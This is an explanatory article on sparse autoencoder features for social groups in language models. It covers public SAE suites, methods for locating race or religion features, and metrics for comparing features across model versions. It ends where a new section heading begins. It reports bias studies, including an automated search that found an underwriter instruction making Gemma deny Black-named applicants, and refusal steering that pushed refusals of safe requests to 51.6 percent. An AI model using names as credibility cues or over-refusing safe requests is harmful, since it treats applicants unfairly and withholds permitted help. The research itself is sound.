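# Stability of sparse autoencoder features for social groups across model variants and sizes

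## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what stability could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can understand. One feature may respond to Chinese text, another to idioms, and some respond to social groups such as Muslims, women or Black patients. People who study bias in language models care about the last kind, and they usually find such features in one particular model. But developers release a model in several sizes, train it further to follow instructions, and soon replace it. A finding about "the feature for Muslims" in one version is much less useful if the next version has no such feature, or has one that behaves differently. Stability is the extent to which features carry over from one version to another, and it depends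 a good deal on what "the same feature" means.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, this list has 4,096 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each tends to be active for many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the model has more concepts to represent than the vector has entries, so it stores each concept as a direction (a pattern across all the entries), and these directions overlap. This works fairly well because any one token involves only a few concepts.

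An SAE tries to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries. The encoder (the upper equation) turns it into $M$ scores, one per feature, where $M$ is usually several times larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ is the sparsity rule, which sets nearly all the scores to zero. In the decoder (the lower equation), each feature has one column of $W_{dec}$, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's score, sums the results, and adds a constant $b_{dec}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ with few features active. The full set of features is the dictionary, $M$ is its width, and L0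 is the average number of features active on a token.

Most public SAEs use one of two sparsity rules. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any score below it to zero, so the number of active features varies from token to token.

A small example with two vector entries and four features shows how a sparse autoencoder works. Let the decoder directions be $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$, $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$ and $d_4=(-1,0)$, let the encoder score each feature by taking the dot product of $x$ with its direction, and let the constants be zero. For $x=(3.0,\,4.2)$, the scores are 3.0, 4.2, 5.16 and −3.0. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only feature 3, and the reconstruction is $5.16\times(0.6,0.8)\approx(3.10,\,4.13)$, close to $x$. JumpReLU with a threshold of 5 on every feature gives the same result. If $x$ is halved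 to $(1.5,\,2.1)$, TopK still keeps feature 3, at 2.58, but under JumpReLU no score reaches 5 and the reconstruction is $(0,0)$. Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features on Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly 50 active per token.

An SAE learns features without being told which concepts to look for. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the public announcement of one set of SAEs, shows a feature that fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on similar phrases elsewhere; researchers worked out only afterwards that it had to do with idioms. The features also depend on the training text. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped one dictionary of 16,384 features and found that a large number concerned programming, probably because the training text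 contained so much code. By the same logic, a social group that the text seldom mentions may get no feature at all. Many researchers call the learned unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept it supposedly stands for. This caution is reasonable, since the training objective rewards good reconstruction from few parts and does not guarantee one concept per unit.

### Group features and stereotype features

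A group feature responds to mentions of a named social group or to cues for it. A stereotype feature is one that researchers select because it separates text that fits a stereotype from other text about the same group. For example, in one bias-test item, as worded in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a grandson and a grandfather are outside a Walmart trying to book a cab on Uber. The question is who was not comfortable using the phone, and the text does not contain the answer. A feature for the word "grandfather" fires when the grandfather appears, whatever answer follows. A stereotype feature should fire when the text identifies the grandfather as the one who was not comfortable using the phone, but not on a neutral completion.

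*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) bases its selection method on this distinction. The method holds the context and the people fixed and varies only the answer, "grandfather" or "grandson". It records each feature's activation on the answer token and ranks features by how well they separate the two answers across many such pairs, so features that respond alike to both rank lower. In this one pair, a feature that simply detects the word "grandfather" also separates the answers perfectly. Only varied pairs can expose such a feature. If the question were who booked the cab with ease, "grandson" would be the stereotyped answer, and the word detector would activate on the non-stereotyped one. The contrast therefore yields candidates, and the paper measures their effect on behaviour separately by ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution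 during a run and observing how the output changes.

Features that drive biased output may seem unrelated to the social group, so a search limited to features about that group can miss them. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examined the features that most influenced a model's guesses about people's professions from their names. The top five responded to formal, academic and technical language, and none appeared to detect ethnic name patterns. Ablating features of this kind cut the measured bias by 6 to 34 percent.

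Conversely, a group can affect the output without having an evident feature. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared prompts about Black and White credit applicants and ranked SAE features by how strongly they varied with race when the credit-relevant facts were held constant. No race feature emerged at any of four layers. Yet steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, showed that demographic information did influence the credit decisions. The paper suggests that the information may be spread over many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too narrow to isolate it. The second explanation is plausible because *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google's model card for a sister set of SAEs, generally recommends widths of 64,000 or 256,000.

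### Which models have public SAEs

Training SAEs for a whole model takes so much computing power that most researchers who want to compare models depend on SAEs published by large laboratories. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. The most important comparison here is between a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and the instruction-tuned model that developers make from it by training it further to answer users.

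Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to Gemma 3. Two suites cover Alibaba's Qwen models. One is the Qwen Team's own *Qwen-Scope* (2026). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which comes from a different Alibaba group. The table gives the coverage for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

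| Suite | Source | SAEs for base models | SAEs for instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, layers 10, 22 and 34 | Gemma 2 9B only, layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, every layer | The same five sizes, every layer |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, every layer | None |
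| Qwen-Scope | *Qwen-Scope* | Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | Qwen3.5-27B, every layer |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | He and colleagues | None | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, every layer; 8B, layers 0–8 |

Only Gemma has SAEs for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model within a single suite. These cover Gemma 2 9B at three layers and all five sizes of Gemma 3 at every layer. For Llama, one can compare Llama Scope with an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that SAE covers only layer 19 and comes from a different team. For Qwen, one suite covers base models and another covers instruction-tuned models, and both include the 1.7B and 8B sizes. The base SAEs use TopK and in-house data, while the instruction-tuned ones use JumpReLU and a public collection of educational web text, so a difference between two features could come from the language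 model, the sparsity rule or the data.

Even the Gemma pairs must be compared with care. McDougall and colleagues made their instruction-tuned SAEs by training each base SAE further on chat responses from the instruction-tuned model. This makes the SAEs easier to compare, but an SAE trained from another will probably resemble it more than an independently trained one would, and some of that resemblance will not come from similarity between the language models. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues do not describe starting from the base SAEs, and they fed both models the same documents, adding only chat markers for the instruction-tuned one. That is arguably the cleaner test, but it covers only two widths and three layers. Gemma Scope 2 does include versions of some SAEs trained from different random starting points, which can be used to check how much features vary when only the SAE changes.

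Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created, is the easiest place to look at these features. It hosts features from all the suites above except the Qwen3-Instruct one, along with SAEs that individual researchers have trained for newer models such as Gemma 4. Each feature has a page with the texts that activate it most strongly and, often, a short label. Visitors can also type a sentence to see which features activate, or use a feature to steer a model.

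Neuronpedia identifies a feature by its model, its SAE and a number, such as number 2 in the 16K-wide SAE at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B. The number has meaning only within that SAE's dictionary. In the toy example, swapping features 1 and 3, along with their encoder weights, thresholds and decoder directions, would leave every reconstruction unchanged, so training does not favor one order over another. In the Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues, the feature they chose for making the model refuse requests is number 10661 at layer 18 in the 1.7B model and number 6848 at layer 19 in the 4B model. Gemma Scope 2 is a partial exception. Number 500 in one of its instruction-tuned dictionaries began as a copy of number 500 in the base dictionary, but further training may have changed it, so whether the two still match needs to be tested.

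### Five things that may or may not be stable

Suppose a base model has a feature for Muslims, and someone asks whether the instruction-tuned version has it too. The simplest check is to compare labels, but a match is little more than a reason to look closer. Labels are usually summaries written by another language model. For Llama Scope, GPT-4o was given the 20 passages that activated a feature most strongly and described what they had in common. Such a label ignores weaker activations, and it need not be unique. In a cluster of 36 features about wars and disasters, drawn from three dictionaries, four are labeled "COVID-19", so at least two of them come from the same dictionary.

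The texts on which a feature activates are better evidence. Llama Scope (He et al.) calls this the encoder view. Two features can be compared by running both models on the same passages and checking whether the features activate in the same places. This works for any two models, even if they differ in size, but the result depends on the passages chosen. It also depends on the sparsity rule. Under TopK, a feature that hasn't changed can become inactive on a token because other features scored higher.

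A feature also has a direction, its column in the decoder, which may stay the same or rotate. Comparing directions makes sense between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Directions usually can't be compared directly between model sizes, because the activation vectors have different lengths, such as 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B also has 4,096 entries, but it and Qwen3-8B were trained separately, so there is no reason why entry 17 should play the same role in both. Comparing their directions first requires some translation between the two spaces.

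For a social group, the best unit to compare may be the whole set of features rather than a single feature. The set can still represent the group when individual features change, and changing the dictionary's width can be enough to change them. Wider dictionaries often split a broad feature into several narrow ones, and sometimes add new ones. For example, the wider Llama Scope dictionary has a feature that fires only on Brexit, and its closest match in the narrower dictionary is a general feature for historical movements. A broad feature for religion could be replaced by separate features for Islam, mosques and Ramadan. Measures of overlap between sets have to allow for these changes, and they need a way to match features between the sets before counting how many they share.

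Finally, stability could mean that a feature keeps the same effect on output, which is what most claims about bias concern. Ablation measures this effect by removing the feature, and steering measures it by adding the feature's direction $d$ to the activation $h$ at some strength $\alpha$, so that $h' = h + \alpha d$. Two features can have the same intended effect but different side effects. For example, the same procedure picked out refusal features in the two Qwen3 models. On XSTest, a test with both safe and unsafe requests, steering with these features raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.5 to 76 percent in the 1.7B model and from 68.5 to 95 percent in the 4B model. Refusals of safe requests rose from 4.4 to 9.6 percent in the 1.7B model, but from 3.2 to 51.6 percent in the 4B model.

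## How features for a named social group are found

A dictionary holds 16,000 features or more, and researchers have to find the one for a given group, such as Muslims, before they can test whether it persists when the model changes. They use five main methods: running a list of group terms through the model, contrasting texts that differ only in the group, training a classifier to predict the group from the features, ranking features by their effect on an answer, and searching the automatic labels. These methods often yield different features, even within a single model.

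### Running a list of group terms

The cheapest procedure needs only a list of words. The researcher puts each term into a short sentence, runs the sentence through the model and the SAE, and typically records each feature's highest score on any token $t$:

$$s_j = \max_t f_j(x_t)$$

The output is the $k$ features with the highest $s_j$. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, for example, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) used sentences such as "This is the Quran" and kept the top 20 features for each.

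A top-20 list always has 20 entries, whether or not the dictionary contains a feature for the group. Some entries may respond to the sentence pattern "This is the", and others to almost anything. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found features in Llama Scope that are active on more than 90 percent of all tokens. One of them, active on about 97 percent, has a label about climate change. Other features respond far more strongly to the marker that opens every text than to any word in it. If such a feature scores highly, it will make the top 20 for Muslims, for Christians and for other topics such as office furniture, so any two lists will overlap for reasons unrelated to the groups. Subtracting each feature's score on neutral sentences removes much of this problem.

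The choice of terms also affects which features are found. "Quran" and "mosque" refer to a book and a building, and the features they activate may not activate on a sentence about a Muslim dentist.

### Contrasting matched texts

Here the input is a set of $N$ text pairs, $a_i$ and $b_i$, that are identical except for the group. For each feature the researcher computes the average difference in score:

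$$d_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_j(a_i) - f_j(b_i)\right]$$

The output is the list of features with the largest differences in either direction. Features that respond equally to both texts cancel out, including those active on nearly every token.

The choice of comparison group also determines which other features cancel out. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, found a "Religious keywords" feature that covers Christians, Muslims and other religions together. Such a feature would cancel out in a contrast between Muslims and Christians but rank near the top in a contrast between Muslims and tall people. The result changes again if the contrast varies something other than the group. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* varied the answer to a question and kept the top three features, so these are candidate stereotype features.

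*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* applied the matched-text idea to mortgage lending. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B had to approve or deny each application in 1,500 pairs. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in the applicant's name. One name was typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The model approved 27.13 percent of the Black-named applications and 27.27 percent of the White-named ones. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the White name and 10 in favor of the Black one, so an audit of the outputs would have found no racial bias.

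The activations did differ between the Black-named and White-named versions of the prompt. At each layer, the study averaged this difference at the last token, where the model makes its decision. The length of the averaged difference vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its largest, it was only about 1 percent of the size of the activation.

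To test whether such a small difference could matter, the study added multiples of it to the activations of 32 White-named applications that the model had approved. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the vector turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Subtracting the vector from approved Black-named applications, which moves them toward the White average, changed few decisions. Since this change to the activations is just as large, the size of the change alone does not explain the denials. Applications that the model had denied rarely became approvals, whether the vector was added or subtracted.

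Two other checks are harder to interpret because the vectors differ in length. Difference vectors between names of the same race flipped far fewer decisions, but they are also much shorter, so the same multiplier gives a weaker push. Steering at late layers did little, but adding the layer 46 vector at layer 24 flipped every approval at a multiplier of only 10. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* concludes that the model keeps amplifying the racial signal while it stops using that signal. The late-layer vector is also longer, so the low multiplier alone does not show that the vector is more potent, though the paper's conclusion may be right.

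The pattern partly carried over to other models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference, but steering worked mainly on Black-named approvals and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering produced no reliable reversals because the model stopped giving coherent answers. Gemma could also show bias without any change to its activations. A second language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants only. The most effective instruction was that the underwriter should favor applicants whose presentation, "including name and regional markers", suggested social credibility. With that instruction, Gemma approved 37.6 percent of White-named applications and 10.0 percent of Black-named ones. Fine-tuning an add-on of 5,888 parameters also made the model discriminate.

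So race information was present and could change decisions, yet the study's search for a race feature, as mentioned earlier, found none. For each feature $j$ and application $i$, the search used a regression:

$$f_{ij} = a_j + \beta_j B_i + c_j \cdot X_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $B_i$ is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 otherwise, $X_i$ holds the financial details and the county, and $e_{ij}$ is the error. Because the pairs match on everything in $X_i$, $\beta_j$ amounts to the average difference $d_j$ from the simple contrast. The study ranked features by the size of $\beta_j$ at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. Some features varied with the names, but the top-ranked ones had no meaning related to race.

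The study suggests that race information is spread over many features or that a dictionary of 16,000 features is too narrow to isolate it. The small size of the difference vector fits the first explanation, and it also means that an SAE could reconstruct the activations well and still lose most of the racial difference. Width is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other researchers found a race feature in smaller Gemma models with dictionaries of the same width. However, they used hospital notes that sometimes state the patient's race, and race is harder to detect in mortgage applications where names are the only clue. Repeating the regression on the wider Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries would help, because finding a single race feature there would show that width was the problem.

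A third possibility is that the feature descriptions are inaccurate. The regression always returns a ranking, so "no race features" is a judgment about what the top features mean, and that judgment relies on their descriptions.

### Predicting the group from the features

A probe reverses the regression: it predicts the group from all the features at once. The input is a set of texts whose group the researcher already knows. For each text, the researcher takes every feature's highest score on any token, which gives a vector $z_i$, and fits a logistic regression:

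$$P(y_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z_i + b)}}$$

Training adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_j |w_j|$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The method returns the features with nonzero weights, in order from largest weight to smallest.

The probe selects features that predict the group in that particular collection of texts, even if they have little to do with the group itself. If five features carry much the same information, the penalty also tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may keep a different one if the sample changes slightly.

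In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) fitted such a probe to hospital discharge summaries from adults who reported their race as Black or White, with one summary per patient. They studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B at a middle layer. They used Gemma Scope's 16,000-feature dictionaries, which were trained on the base models, so the study relies on these dictionaries still working on the tuned models.

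In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American". Ahsan and Wallace used the AUROC to measure how well this feature alone separated Black from White patients. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen Black patient's summary scores higher than a randomly chosen White patient's, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature reached 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

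They then read the passages that activated the feature most. It fired on "Black" and "African-American", as expected, and on mentions of preterm labor and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black patients. But it also fired on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police and cocaine use. A feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern.

The procedure may favor a feature that mixes race with stigma. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mention race, so a feature that fired solely on the words "Black" and "African-American" would score zero for nearly every patient and would help the probe little. A feature that also fires on mentions of jail and cocaine would be more useful. The 2B dictionary contains another candidate, described as the presence of the term "African-American", but the probe did not rank it in the top five. The other four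 features in the top five had descriptions about patient interactions, diagnoses, dementia and people in authority. They are not race features and probably reflect which patients this hospital treated.

The association with stigma is still real, whichever procedure finds it. Ahsan and Wallace tested whether it affects the models' answers. They gave each model 500 short hospital histories and asked it to state the patient's race and say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Then they raised the feature's score and asked again. The share of "Yes" answers to the risk question rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 points in the 9B model. With the score raised, the 2B model described the patient as Black in 100 percent of answers and the 9B model did so in 78 percent. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

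Steering with features for White patients changed the share of "Yes" answers by −1 and +9 points. The comparison is not quite like-for-like, because Ahsan and Wallace took these features from later layers and, in the 9B model, used a strength setting 15 times as high. They used later layers because the candidate features in the middle layers fired on any use of the word "white", including "white blood cell". They had also chosen the strength partly by how many "Yes" answers it produced, which favors large effects.

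The "Black" feature also fires on mentions of gunshot wounds and police altercations, so raising its activation may signal violence to the model as well as race. The experiment is good evidence that this feature changes predictions about violence, but weaker evidence that the patient's race alone changes them.

### Ranking features by their effect on an answer

Another approach starts from the output. The researcher chooses prompts with a measurable answer, such as "Yes" or "No", and defines a margin $m$ as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". (A logit is the model's raw score for a word, before it converts scores to probabilities.) The effect of a feature is the change in the margin when the researcher sets its score to zero, summed over tokens:

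$$E_j = \sum_t \left[m(x) - m(x \mid f_j(x_t) = 0)\right]$$

An exact calculation needs a separate run for every feature and token, so researchers usually estimate the effect from the slope of the margin with respect to each feature. They then rank the features by $E_j$.

The ranking depends on the question asked. It is also not inherently tied to any group, so the highest-ranked features can be ones for general style or for saying yes, such as the academic-language features behind the guesses about professions in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. To find group features, a researcher must either compare effects between groups or filter the ranking by another method.

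Ahsan and Wallace filtered features by their descriptions, keeping those related to race or ethnicity (seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model). They then measured the effects of these features on four clinical tasks. Three tasks were to predict whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids, and the fourth was to decide whether to give pain medication. The notes differed only in the patient's race and, in the pain task, the name.

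Race changed the margin by 0.15 to 0.51 in all five combinations of task and model tested. At 0.51, the odds of a "Yes" are about 1.7 times as high for a Black patient. Gemma 2 2B was more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, while Gemma 2 9B was less likely to.

The race features explained little of this. None had an effect above about 0.07. Ablating all of them together changed the margin by at most 2.9 percent, and ablating them at five layers at once did no better. The gap between Black and White patients narrowed by 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids and by 0.03 from 0.18 for gestational hypertension. In the other three cases it hardly changed. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected.

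Ablation worked much better on a simpler task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the 2B model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88 percent of the patients were Black. Ablating the single "Black" feature cut this share to 46 percent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64 percent. For gestational hypertension, the share fell from 85 percent to 52 percent with ablation and to 71 percent with the instruction. For fibroids, in the 9B model, it fell from 99 percent to 73 percent with ablation and to 84 percent with the instruction.

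Ahsan and Wallace suggest that simple tasks may use a localized representation of race, while in realistic ones race is spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. Another, simpler reason to expect the difference is that the invented patient's race is part of the text the model writes, so a feature that promotes the word "Black" directly affects the measured outcome. In the clinical questions, race is a word or two in a note of several hundred tokens, and the outcome is a judgment about something else.

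### Searching the labels

The last procedure is to search a database of automatically generated feature labels for a word such as "Muslim" and return the features whose labels match. The search takes seconds, and anyone can run it on a site like Neuronpedia. The results depend entirely on the labels, which can misdescribe what activates a feature and omit what fails to activate it.

Feature labels can be unreliable partly because they come from general text. In the 2B model, Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labeled as vehicle maintenance and repairs fired on heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, labeled as highway development, fired on "bypass" in the surgical sense. They had a language model write new descriptions from clinical passages, but these also needed checking, since one feature described as Russian ethnicity responded to any ethnicity.

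Some features respond to spelling. Ronge and colleagues found one labeled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for Morocco fires on "morsel" and "morals". They also found five coffee features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label, and checked which feature responded most to each list. The feature with the matching label responded most to its list in only two of the five cases. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

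In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested how well features from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B detect the concepts in their labels, using only ten concepts. The average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.89 for a direction built from 25 example sentences per concept. They also had a language model read the labels of active features to determine whether a model had been fine-tuned to assume that its user was a man or a woman. This worked 72 percent of the time when they kept only the labels that mention gender, but no better than guessing when they used all the labels.

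Labels also fail when the same content appears in another form. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one to the other. Karne chose features that had labels describing content and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Such a feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence, and the table gives the percentage of cases in which it did not.

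| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

A feature labeled "political leaders" failed to fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a speech by Hu. Selecting features on English and Russian makes the results for those languages look better, so the measured gap between them and Serbian is probably too large. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets is fair, and at layer 53 the features miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired earlier counts as a miss, and scanning whole texts would give lower miss rates. Still, a feature's label doesn't show which languages or scripts it fails on, which is a serious problem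 for a group that people often write about in Arabic, Urdu or Turkish.

A feature can fail to activate on English text that closely resembles its best examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens without using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested were easy to interpret by the usual automatic score. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

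The quality of the new passages does not seem to explain the failures. Human judges rated 79 percent of 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of genuine activating passages.

About 6 percent of the interpretable features miss at least half of the texts they appear to describe. The method covers only features that fire fairly often, which might exclude a feature for a small social group. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. Widening a dictionary to isolate a group may therefore produce a feature that misses more of the relevant text.

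One known reason a feature misses relevant text is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has fired. Tian and colleagues describe a feature for mathematics that doesn't fire on text about algebra. Similarly, a feature for Muslims might not fire on a passage about Ramadan.

### Five answers for one group

The following example is an illustration, and its features are invented. A researcher wants the feature for Muslims in one model, at one layer, with one dictionary. Depending on the procedure, the result could be any of these:

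| Procedure | Input | Feature it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Group terms | "This is the Quran", "This is a mosque" | Sacred texts and places of worship in any religion |
| Matched texts | "My neighbor is Muslim" and "My neighbor is Christian" | The word "Muslim" |
| Probe | News articles that are or are not about Muslims | Conflict in the Middle East |
| Effect on an answer | "Should this traveler get extra screening?" | Airport security |
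| Label search | "Muslim" | A feature labeled "references to Muslims" that also fires on "muslin" |

All five results are defensible, but they support very different claims. The probe's feature would suggest that the model ties Muslims to war, while the matched-text feature would not. That connection may instead come from what the newspapers chose to report.

In Ahsan and Wallace's study, the probe's top five features for the 2B model and the seven they selected by description share only the "Black" feature. The same is true of the top five and the nine selected by description for the 9B model. If either pair of lists had come from two different models, a reader might well have concluded that race features are unstable.

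A comparison between models therefore has to use the same procedure and the same texts for both, and even that is not always enough. If instruction tuning taught a model to refuse the question about the traveler, the effect ranking would change completely, perhaps with a refusal feature at the top, even if the feature for the word "Muslim" stayed the same.

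## How overlap between two sets of features is measured

Suppose a researcher runs the same procedure on two models and gets a list of 20 features for Muslims from each. Before measuring how much the lists overlap, the researcher has to decide when a feature in one list counts as the same as a feature in the other. The researcher can compare feature numbers, directions or activations, but these comparisons can give different answers for the same pair.

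### Shared numbers and Jaccard overlap

The simplest rule is that two features are the same if they have the same number. This works only within one dictionary, for example when a researcher applies a base model's SAE to both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. The researcher can then count the shared features and turn the count into a score, the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

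The score ranges from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical sets), and for partly overlapping sets it is lower than many readers would expect. Two lists of 20 features with 10 in common contain 30 distinct features, so their score is 10/30, or 0.33, even though they share half their entries.

The score also depends on the sizes of the sets. If one set has 15 features and the other has 100, the score cannot exceed 0.15, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Such differences occur among Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, some of which are designed for 10 to 20 active features per token and others for 60 to 150. For unequal sets, it helps to also report containment, $|A \cap B| / |A|$, the share of $A$ that also appears in $B$. Neither score is weighted by strength, so a feature that barely passes its threshold counts as much as the strongest one.

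### Cosine similarity of decoder directions

Separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering, so the comparison needs some other property of the features. A common choice is the angle between their decoder directions $d$ and $d'$:

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert d' \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 2,304 dimensions, for example, their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Many researchers use 0.7 as the cutoff for a match, and a value that high is very unlikely to occur by chance.

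A high cosine between two features' decoder directions doesn't show that the features respond to the same thing. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder determines what it adds to the activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-160M, a small open research model. Feature 2081 in one of its dictionaries fires on "they", and feature 3844 fires on "he" and "she". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.759, but on fresh text the two features never fired on the same token.

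If these features came from two different models, a cutoff of 0.7 would accept "he/she" as the counterpart of "they". Features for different groups, such as Muslims and Christians, could also have similar directions and be wrongly matched if both mainly represent something like "religious group".

Cases like the pronoun pair are fairly common. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5 percent of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 fired at largely separate positions, while only 29.9 percent were near-duplicates. In the rest, the two features overlapped partly, or one fired mostly where the other did.

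Decoder cosine seems better evidence about effects. In another Pythia-160M dictionary, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". They fired together on 7 of the 366 tokens where either was active, but their decoder cosine is 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both raised the logit of the next word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. This is one pair and one target word, but it shows how two features can have similar effects and different triggers.

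Two features can be connected even when their cosine is low. In Pythia-160M, cosine missed most of the strong causal links between features in adjacent layers, according to *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026).

### Correlation of activations on the same tokens

The alternative is to ignore directions and compare when features fire. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records the score of feature $j$ in the first, $f_j(t)$, and of feature $k$ in the second, $g_k(t)$, on every token $t$. The correlation is

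$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t \left(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\right)\left(g_k(t)-\bar g_k\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \left(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \left(g_k(t)-\bar g_k\right)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over all tokens. A value near 1 means that the two features rise and fall together. A cruder version takes the Jaccard overlap of the two sets of tokens on which the features fire.

The two models' activation vectors can differ in length, but both models have to split the text into the same tokens. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compared only models that share a tokenizer. When the tokenizers differ, a researcher could compare each feature's highest score in a whole passage, but would no longer know which word triggered it.

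The choice of text matters a great deal for features that represent social groups. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens of web text for the Gemma models. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in that sample, far too rarely to estimate a correlation. Text chosen to mention the group often would solve this problem, but it could also make different features correlate because their topics appear together. In a set of articles about Ramadan, for example, a feature for Muslims and a feature for fasting would be active in many of the same passages.

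### One-to-one and many-to-one matching

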